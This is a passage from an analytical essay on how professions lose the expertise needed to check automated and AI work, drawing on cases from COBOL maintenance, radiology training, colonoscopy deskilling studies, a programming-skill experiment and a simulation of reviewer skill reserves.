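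The nuclear industry regained expertise by building reactors. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025) treats the completion of Vogtle as evidence that American industry can still train a skilled workforce and develop supply chains. Utilities told the government that they valued having a finished design and trained workers, according to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024). Those workers will remain available only if somebody orders another reactor soon. After the Folz review, EDF set aside €100 million for a programme to restore skills and quality, which was much less than the cost of learning on the job at Flamanville.

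### COBOL and the unemployment claims of 2020

COBOL is a programming language from 1959 that banks, insurers and governments still use for payments and records. Few young programmers learn it. Managers have long known that a shortage was coming. In 2016, GAO reported that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems.

The shortage of COBOL programmers became widely known in April 2020. The pandemic had pushed new American unemployment claims to around six million a week; the previous record was under 700,000. State systems stalled, and New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Many reports blamed the failures on the old language.

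The historian of computing Mar Hicks gave a different explanation that year in the magazine *Logic*. In New Jersey, the website where people filed claims broke, while the COBOL programs behind it kept working. The website was written in Java, a newer language. Florida had replaced its old system in 2013 for about $77 million, yet it had some of the worst failures in the country. Both examples point to a lack of capacity and investment, which can cause a system to fail whatever language it is written in.

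However, states with COBOL systems performed worse on average. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, by the economist Michael Navarrete, estimates that the share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose by at least 2.1 percentage points more in those states than in others. Card spending there fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to the other states. A state that still runs COBOL has probably neglected other parts of its system too, so these differences reflect old systems more than the language or a shortage of programmers. But the shortage did matter when the rules changed. Congress added a flat $600 a week to every claim partly because many states could not quickly reprogram their systems to pay a percentage of each worker's former wage.

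Documents can replace people to a greater extent with COBOL than in the nuclear cases, because the program is a complete record of what the computer does, though not of why. A line that rounds a payment down may be a mistake or may implement a court ruling from 1987, and another program may now depend on it. Such a line is the software equivalent of Fogbank's impurity, but it survives in the code, where a careful reader can find it.

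Replacing such a system used to take years of that reading. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent about five years and more than A$1 billion replacing its core banking platform. AI has made the reading much faster. Morgan Stanley told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that its own tool had worked through nine million lines of old code in about five months, saving developers 280,000 hours by the bank's own estimate. The tool turns the code, including COBOL, into plain-English specifications that developers use to write the modern version. In February 2026 IBM, which sells the mainframe computers that run much of the world's COBOL, lost about 13% of its market value in a day after Anthropic promoted its coding tool for this kind of work. The fall reflects investors' expectations about such tools.

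AI agents also rewrote several large modern programs during 2026. Engineers can check a translation of an old system by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing every payment to the cent, which takes no knowledge of COBOL. The comparison covers only the cases they run, so a rule that applies once in twenty years may go unchecked. When the two versions disagree, or agree on a result that looks wrong, someone who knows benefits law or banking has to decide what the correct payment is. The scarce experts for that decision are people who know the business, and they may never have written code.

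### A pause in production compared with automation

Fogbank and the reactors are imperfect analogies for AI because in those cases production stopped. Factories closed, suppliers left, and both makers and checkers lost practice. When AI takes over junior work, contracts and programs still get written, usually in greater numbers. The tools, records and customers remain, along with a steady supply of real cases that people could learn from if someone paid them to. In this respect, automation should damage expertise less than a pause in production does.

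Automation could also hide a loss of expertise better than a factory closure does. A closed factory is hard to overlook, and the NNSA put Fogbank on its list of risks seven years before the bad batches appeared. When production resumed, the material failed its tests and everyone involved knew there was a problem. With automation there may be no failed restart, because the work still arrives on time. If the reviewers have become worse at finding errors, they report fewer of them, which looks like an improvement. The loss of skill in Gan and Gan's simulation stayed hidden in much the same way.

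Of the three cases, COBOL most resembles automation, because the systems kept paying people every day while those who understood them retired. The loss was tolerable for decades because the programs did the same thing each time and changed slowly, so a handful of veterans could maintain them. It became a serious problem when circumstances changed suddenly and many states needed the same few people at once. A profession that relies on AI for new work each day would be less protected, because each contract or diagnosis is a new chance for error and has no old version to compare it with.

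## Radiology: what happened after the advice to stop training radiologists

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, recommended that we stop training them because he expected AI to do the work better soon. American hospitals instead trained more radiologists than before, and they still don't have enough.

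### What Hinton predicted

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. *Is the singularity near* quotes more of his remarks, including that it might take ten years, but "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which was not. The advice could be wrong even if the prediction was right, because it also depended on how many scans doctors would order, what else radiologists do, and whether hospitals could legally and financially do without them.

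In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in his forecast and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That July, in Digital Watch's interview *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had been off by about a factor of three, partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. Tripling his original five years would move the date to about 2031.

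Hinton gave a fuller explanation in June 2026, in the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had not expected cheaper reading to lead to so many more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who did not much like people and spent all day interpreting images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists helping on a few very tricky ones. He said he did not know whether there would be fewer radiologists than today.

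### Applications and training places since 2001

American medical students enter a specialty through the Match, in which they and the training programmes rank each other and an algorithm pairs them. Most places in diagnostic radiology start after a year of general clinical training and last four years, so a student who matches in 2026 finishes in 2031. Nearly all trainees then do a fellowship in a subspecialty.

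The table covers only these places. The 2026 figures come from *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026), published by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the Match. The earlier figures are mostly NRMP's too, as compiled in *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor* (Shi, 2015), *2019 Match Data* (by the forum user sievert_fever, 2019) and *Match Day 2025* (Radiology Business, 2025), and by the imaging news site AuntMinnie (2026). An applicant is anyone who ranked at least one radiology programme, even as a fallback.

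| Year | Places | Applicants | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 738 | 1,503 | 2.04 |
| 2009 | 944 | 1,543 | 1.63 |
| 2015 | 999 | 1,141 | 1.14 |
| 2019 | 965 | 1,520 | 1.58 |
| 2023 | 1,006 | 2,014 | 2.00 |
| 2024 | 1,017 | 1,880 | 1.85 |
| 2025 | 1,057 | 1,759 | 1.66 |
| 2026 | 1,083 | 1,741 | 1.61 |

The low point came in 2015, a year before Hinton spoke, when programmes filled only 86.3% of their places. Shi, who had just gone through the Match, blamed a stagnant job market after the recession, falling use of imaging and the growth of remote reading. Fellow students had also warned her that pay would fall and that "machines are going to take over". Some students therefore already feared automation, but it was one of several worries, and the weak job market could explain most of the drop.

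Hinton's remark became famous, but applications then rose, and by 2019 they were a third higher than in 2015. Interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures, had its own training places by then and attracted 319 applicants. In 2023 diagnostic radiology filled every place. If the advice put students off, other influences, such as pay and a better job market, outweighed it.

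Applications have fallen by 14% since the 2023 peak. Francis Deng, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins who analyses the Match, offered two explanations to Radiology Business in 2025. He estimated that only 67% of applicants matched in 2023, which probably deterred weaker candidates and those who wanted radiology as a backup. He said students were also unsure how AI would affect the specialty, especially after language models became able to process images. Deng estimated that the match rate had risen to 81% by 2025, and he expected applications to recover once students noticed that getting in had become easier.

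The 2026 results fit that expectation a little better than they fit a growing fear of AI. The total fell by only 1%, and the number of final-year applicants from US medical schools that award the MD rose from 1,038 to 1,050. Programmes filled 98.4% of the places in the table. Diagnostic and interventional programmes together offered 1,478 places, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

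### What medical students say about AI

Surveys suggest a larger effect than the applications do. In one, summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, students at 32 US medical schools anonymously ranked radiology as a specialty choice with and without AI. One in six of those who would have ranked it first did not do so because of AI. About half of those who put radiology in their top three were still concerned about AI. Students may not know what they would have chosen without AI, and they could change their minds before applying.

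A 2026 survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents had more mixed results. RT Medical, which sells imaging software, reports that 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty, 57% reported a slight or moderate influence and 35% reported none. Among those interested in radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. These figures are rough. Only 13% of the sample, about 52 people, ranked radiology first, and RT Medical contradicts itself about those interested in radiology, reporting that 91% said AI influenced their thinking but also that 33% said it had no influence.

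Respondents who believed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists were 50% less likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical concludes that the belief changes career choices, but students' interest in radiology could instead affect what they believe. Students who want to become radiologists have a reason to doubt the forecast, and others have little reason to look into it.

Even if the American figure is right, deterring applicants need not reduce the number of radiologists. In 2026, 1,741 people applied for 1,083 places. If AI deterred one in six potential applicants, about 2,090 would otherwise have applied for the same places. Past years suggest how far applications could fall before programmes had serious trouble filling places. In 2014, with 1.28 applicants per place, 6% of places stayed empty in the Match, and in 2015, with 1.14, 14% did. Applications would have to fall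 by another 21% to return to the 2014 ratio. Until then, deterrence mainly affects who becomes a radiologist, which could still matter if the students most interested in AI are among those deterred.

### Why more training places have not ended the shortage

If the number of training places limits the supply of radiologists, adding places should increase it, but the supply has grown slowly. A 2026 Yale study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, found that radiology training places rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025, from 1,090 to 1,449. The number of practising radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, from 34,328 to 38,306. Because the population also grew, the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

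The different periods make the gap look larger than it is. Nearly all the new radiologists at work in 2022 had entered the Match by 2017, so places added later could not yet have affected the count. The study also compares a yearly intake with a total that took decades to build up. The 359 extra places a year equal only about 1% of the practising workforce, so a one-third increase in training takes many years to change the total much.

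Radiologists have also been leaving faster. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the profession's main American association, the share who left each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Most of the increase came before the pandemic. In a workforce of 38,306, that is about 540 more departures a year, more than enough to offset the 359 extra places. The worked example was also sensitive to the share of experts who leave.

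A country can also have enough radiologists overall but too few who can detect a particular kind of error. The number of radiologists who work mostly with children fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023, while the profession as a whole grew. ACR also found that subspecialists were 37% more likely to leave than generalists. Having more general radiologists does little to help a hospital that needs someone to check an AI reading of an infant's scan.

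The most detailed forecasts come from ACR's research arm, the Neiman Health Policy Institute. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. It uses records from 2014 to 2023 to estimate departures based on years in practice. If training places keep growing on their trend since 2005, the model projects 52,591 radiologists in 2055, 40% more than in 2023. If places stay at their 2024 level, it projects 47,119, or 26% more.

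If no training places are added and radiologists keep leaving at the higher rate seen since the pandemic, the number of radiologists would grow by 20.9%. The institute expects imaging to grow by between 17%, for MRI, and 25%, for CT. On these assumptions, the present shortage would continue but not get much worse.

Several radiologists objected to forecasting thirty years ahead. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* quotes Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Texas, calling it "a fool's errand". He pointed out that AI, a rise in scans per patient or more reading by other clinicians could each change the result. Eric Christensen, the forecast's lead author, called the criticism fair but replied that departures and training places matter regardless of AI's effect, and that the critics had offered no alternative forecast.

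White's objection is strong on the question of a shortage. If AI cut the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 20%, that would offset a 25% increase in scans, and a workforce 20.9% larger would then have more radiologists than needed. The projections are more useful for showing how slowly supply responds than for predicting whether there will be enough radiologists.

### What imaging AI can do

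For one disease, part of Hinton's prediction came true within a year. In a test, CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The researcher Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models by 2025. Most looked for a single finding in one type of image. About 60% dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up only a minority of imaging. A model's accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital whose data its developer had not used.

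An older technology shows that good test results may not carry over to the clinic. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, after radiologists did better with it than without it in trials. Researchers later analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. By 2010 American clinics still used such software on about three-quarters of mammograms, partly because Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid $7 extra for it. One possible reason for the disappointing results is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag.

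The tools now do more than find one abnormality at a time. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Kay Wu, 2026) describes systems that measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and flag findings a radiologist might miss. Some also draft a preliminary interpretation or suggest a diagnosis.

Few AI tools are cleared to work without a doctor. The FDA distinguishes autonomous tools from those that assist a physician, and makers of autonomous tools must show that the software will refuse any image it cannot handle. One of the few cleared tools, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, so it covers none of radiology's main work. It may be used only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. In radiology, Medicare and Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes)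 pay for a study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Some malpractice insurers also do not cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

These rules require a human to be involved, so we don't yet know what would happen in radiology if hospitals could choose whether to involve one. The rules also make it hard to tell how much of the demand for radiologists comes from their skill and how much from the requirement for a physician's signature.

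### Why demand for radiologists rose

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. About 4,333 radiology posts were open in March 2026, and posts took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay had reached $571,000 in 2025. The American population had aged and more people had health insurance, both of which increase the number of scans whether or not AI reads them.

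Faster reading probably also adds to demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT within a year. Mousa recounts that nobody lost their job. Results came back sooner, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008. Hinton says he overlooked this elastic demand.

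AI has probably caused only a small part of the recent growth. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and the time it saves has been modest. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist whose company sells a tool that writes the conclusions of reports, says the tool saves nearly an hour per shift. If every radiologist saved an hour of an eight-hour shift while the work grew by 25%, hospitals would still need about 9% more radiologists.

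A 2012 study followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If that share held everywhere, software that did all the reading would still leave nearly two-thirds of the job. One reader of Mousa's article replied that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read images. The study is old and covers only hospital staff, so it probably overstates how much of the profession's work falls outside Hinton's prediction.

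### If programmes had taken the advice

If American programmes had taken no one from the 2017 Match onwards, the effect would not have appeared until 2022, when the first missing class would have finished. By the end of 2026, five classes of about 1,100 people would be missing. That is around 5,500 people, or 14% of the radiologists who were practising in 2022. If programmes reopened in 2027, their first graduates would arrive in 2032, and the gap would have grown to about 11,000 by then.

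Hospitals would have faced this gap on top of the current shortage, while rules still required a physician to read each scan. Patients would probably have waited longer, and doctors from other specialties would probably have read more of the scans. Hospitals might also have pushed regulators to allow autonomous reading sooner, when fewer radiologists would have been available to check whether it worked.

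Training too many radiologists has a downside too. Radiologists practise for about 35 years on average, so someone who matches in 2026 can expect to work until the 2060s. If AI overtakes radiologists at reading scans around 2031, as Hinton's correction implies, it will do so as this student qualifies, whereas the class of 2017 will already have practised for about nine years. The 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have caused a serious shortage, but it could be closer to right for a student choosing today. However, a surplus is easier to correct than a shortage, which takes at least five years to fill.

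Gans argues that radiology should make people less worried about other jobs, because it looked unusually easy to automate and is thriving. This inference is weaker for work that lacks the physician licensing, payment rules and malpractice insurers that slow automation in radiology. The case also mostly concerns narrow tools that doctors used as assistants, so it offers little evidence about AI that can read any scan, compare it with the patient's history and write the full report.

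A record number of training places doesn't show that trainees are learning to judge scans. Wu warns of "never-skilling", in which people who have AI help from the start never develop some of the skills they need to notice its mistakes. She suggests having trainees interpret an image before they see the AI's answer. Programmes have expanded partly because rising demand gives them enough cases to teach with. If AI reads most routine scans alone, trainees could see fewer of them even while the total number of scans keeps growing.

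In their recent commentary *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026) go further, arguing that AI "may be eliminating the way in" to the occupation. Their evidence concerns radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. They estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for its size, and employers there made roughly one hire for every four advertisements. This is a shortage of workers rather than of entry-level jobs. For radiologists, the way in has widened, with more training places in 2026 than in any earlier year.

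## Colonoscopy and coding: whether skill survives when AI does the routine work

A profession can lose its ability to check AI work if its experts stop practising, even if none of them leave. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the normal running of a plant and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong, but operators used to practise by doing the normal running. An operator who once ran the plant well and has since only watched it "may now be an inexperienced one", and takeovers happen when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual.

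Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing whether their actions worked. The first operators of automated plants had run them by hand and could rely on those skills, but nobody could expect later generations to have them. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

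### Pilots and recent practice

Aviation provided some of the first tests of this idea. Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that flying requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the skills that suffered: keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These skills are closer to checking AI work than hand-flying is.

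Hand-flying also depends on practice, according to two studies that Gan and Gan summarise. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found a link between pilots' manual handling in a simulator and how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. But nobody assigned these pilots to practise more or less, so those who flew by hand more often may have differed in other ways.

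The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to tell how often pilots were doing so.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In many trials, AI tools raise the rate by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

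Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the examinations they did without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those they did without AI in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool's introduction, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

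In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients' examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors had also become much busier. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this workload could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. So the workload, and possibly the kind of patient, changed within weeks of the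 tool's arrival. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which could have shown whether they were hurrying.

The results with the tool switched on also suggest another cause. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a separate trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the tool could not make up for it, or something else was lowering detection both with and without AI.

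The fall was also uneven across doctors and centres. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and that of the 14 male doctors from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. On these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

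The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but there were too few examinations to rule out chance. Margondai and colleagues report a critic's objection that the lack of a statistically significant fall is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The size of the fall weakens that objection. The critic has a better case on advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because the doctors found 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

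Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss other trends over time because, they argue, such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, the doctors were also unlikely to lose much skill that quickly. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. Doctors could probably break a habit of waiting for a marker faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

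Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, describe a third possibility they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless unless the tool is missing or wrong, and recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

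### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had performed over 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

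| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their rate was higher afterwards mostly because of which of them did the examinations in that phase. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start.

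The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with an interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so the two intervals overlap. The studies also differ in timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors no longer have the tool. That would help a hospital that gives up AI permanently more than one whose tool fails temporarily, because doctors at the second hospital would be in much the same position as the Polish ones.

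The flat result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret, because beginners should improve. Their first and third phases were about 17 months apart on average, so an unchanged detection rate could mean they missed learning that would otherwise have happened. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, and these doctors were already finding more polyps than their experienced colleagues. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

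Two other studies give some reassurance. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in the later work of trainees who had learned with AI, but the study included only six doctors. A recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

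### Experience and automation bias

A doctor who performs excellently without AI may still have automation bias and follow the tool when it is wrong. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that even experts follow an imperfect aid's bad advice and miss problems it fails to flag. It also found that training and instructions had not prevented this. Budzyń and colleagues describe an experiment with mammograms in which physicians detected less when they merely expected AI support.

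Experience seems to affect how much doctors use the tool. In Norway it helped inexperienced doctors but made no clear difference to experienced ones, some of whom may have ignored it. Pedersen and colleagues mention aversion to algorithms as one possible reason. Doctors who ignore the tool avoid its mistakes but also lose its help. To find out which group its mistakes mislead more, researchers would have to show both groups cases where the tool is known to be wrong.

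### Learning a programming library with AI

The clearest experiment on people acquiring a skill comes from software. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, worked with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could produce the full solution on request. Everyone had 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and then to retrieve records while handling errors for missing ones. They then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

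The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, although a 4.15-point gap would put the second nearer 65%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The scores differed most on debugging questions, which are the closest to checking because they ask what is wrong with a piece of code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

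Some people learned well with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
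| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, and were faster than everyone except those who delegated everything. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone who asks good questions about a library may already understand more than someone who pastes in an error message, and would then have scored higher with any method.

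The experiment is also limited evidence about how people become experts. Over half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years and were learning one new tool. They took the quiz immediately after the task, and Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, which encourages delegating to the AI. The results may understate the effect of newer tools, since Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which require fewer questions from the user.

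Other trials have found both harm and benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a proctored experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The average effect of AI on learning therefore probably depends on how many people in a trial use it to avoid the work. At a firm, deadlines affect that share, because junior staff who are short of time have little reason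 to ask for hints.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Unlike a novice who never learned, an expert who stops practising has an earlier score to compare with and perhaps enough remaining skill to relearn quickly. The colonoscopy studies mostly compare doctors with their own past performance, so they cannot show how skilled a beginner would have become without AI. Measuring that requires a group that trains without AI, and such groups are getting harder to form. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

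The two kinds of loss also affect a profession at different times. If experts lose skill, verification capacity falls within months, even though the headcount stays the same. If novices fail to gain it, the effect appears when they are due to take over from the experts, as it does after a cut in hiring. The "never-skilling" that Wu fears in radiology would take years to observe, whereas the coding experiment lasted about an hour. The experiment is good evidence that delegation can prevent someone from learning a specific thing, but weak evidence about whether a whole career of delegation would produce a poor checker.

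### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan's simulation shows why a sensible organisation might let its people's skills decline. It compares three organisations that differ only in how much information their automated checker provides. All the figures are simulated.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
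|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, evidence from people and from the checker adds up in the square of the sensitivity index d′:

(d′)² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

The 0.25 is what people can detect without special training. Human skill is 5.12 in the first organisation and 0.48 in the third, and the checker contributes 2.25 in the first and 16 in the third. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good work, raising staff from the lower skill level to the higher one would increase the share of errors caught from 53% to 87% with the first organisation's weak checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the third's strong one. The extra skill costs the same in both cases, so the third organisation does not pay for it, even though it would be very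 valuable if the checker failed.

Over a long simulated history in which the checker is down a fifth of the time, the third organisation still misses fewer errors than the first, 8.8% against 15.0%. But during the interruptions it misses 41.3%, against the first's 23.0%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does during an interruption, and an attacker who could choose the moment would choose the start of one. Requiring every organisation to be able to catch half of all errors at any time would add about 15% to the third's costs and nothing to the others'. A cheaper emergency measure is for the third organisation's reviewers to be more suspicious. If they reject 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails.

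The result depends on skill being less valuable when the checker is good. If skilled reviewers get more out of the tool than unskilled ones do, the employer has a reason to keep them in practice, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that the result may then fail. They also note that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation does not isolate the mechanism in their model.

### How large a reserve must be

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails, but training takes time to work. In Gan and Gan's example, staff need a capability of 1 to meet the required standard, they lose 10% of it each period, and training that begins when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, so they are below the standard almost at once. To be at 1 in the last period before help arrives, they must start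 at

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

They then decline to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000. The exponent is three because the first decision comes before any loss. With a lag of eight periods, the starting level would have to be 2.09, more than twice the requirement.

Capability here means human skill as it enters the formula for d′, so 37% more capability does not mean 37% more staff or 37% more errors caught. If we use the 0.25 from the simulation and assume reviewers reject 5% of good work, they would have to catch about 60% of errors at the start of the four periods to still catch half at the end. The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already due to qualify, if people stay in practice by checking by hand during the interruption, or if the work can wait.

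### Testing reviewers with and without the tool

Gan and Gan's test with planted errors can measure these quantities if reviewers take it twice on new cases, once with the tool and once without it. In the simulation, the intermediate organisation catches 91.1% of errors with its checker and 50.0% without it, rejecting 5% of good work both times. Its d′ is 2.993 with the checker and 1.645 without. The squares are 8.96 and 2.71, so the people contribute 2.71 and the checker adds 6.25.

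The organisation should also score the tool alone on the same cases. If the tool's squared score is 6.25 but it adds only 4 when people use it, then either the people and the tool detect the same things or people are not using the tool's evidence well, for example because they defer to it. Repeating the test on current work can also reveal that a tool has got worse without anyone noticing.

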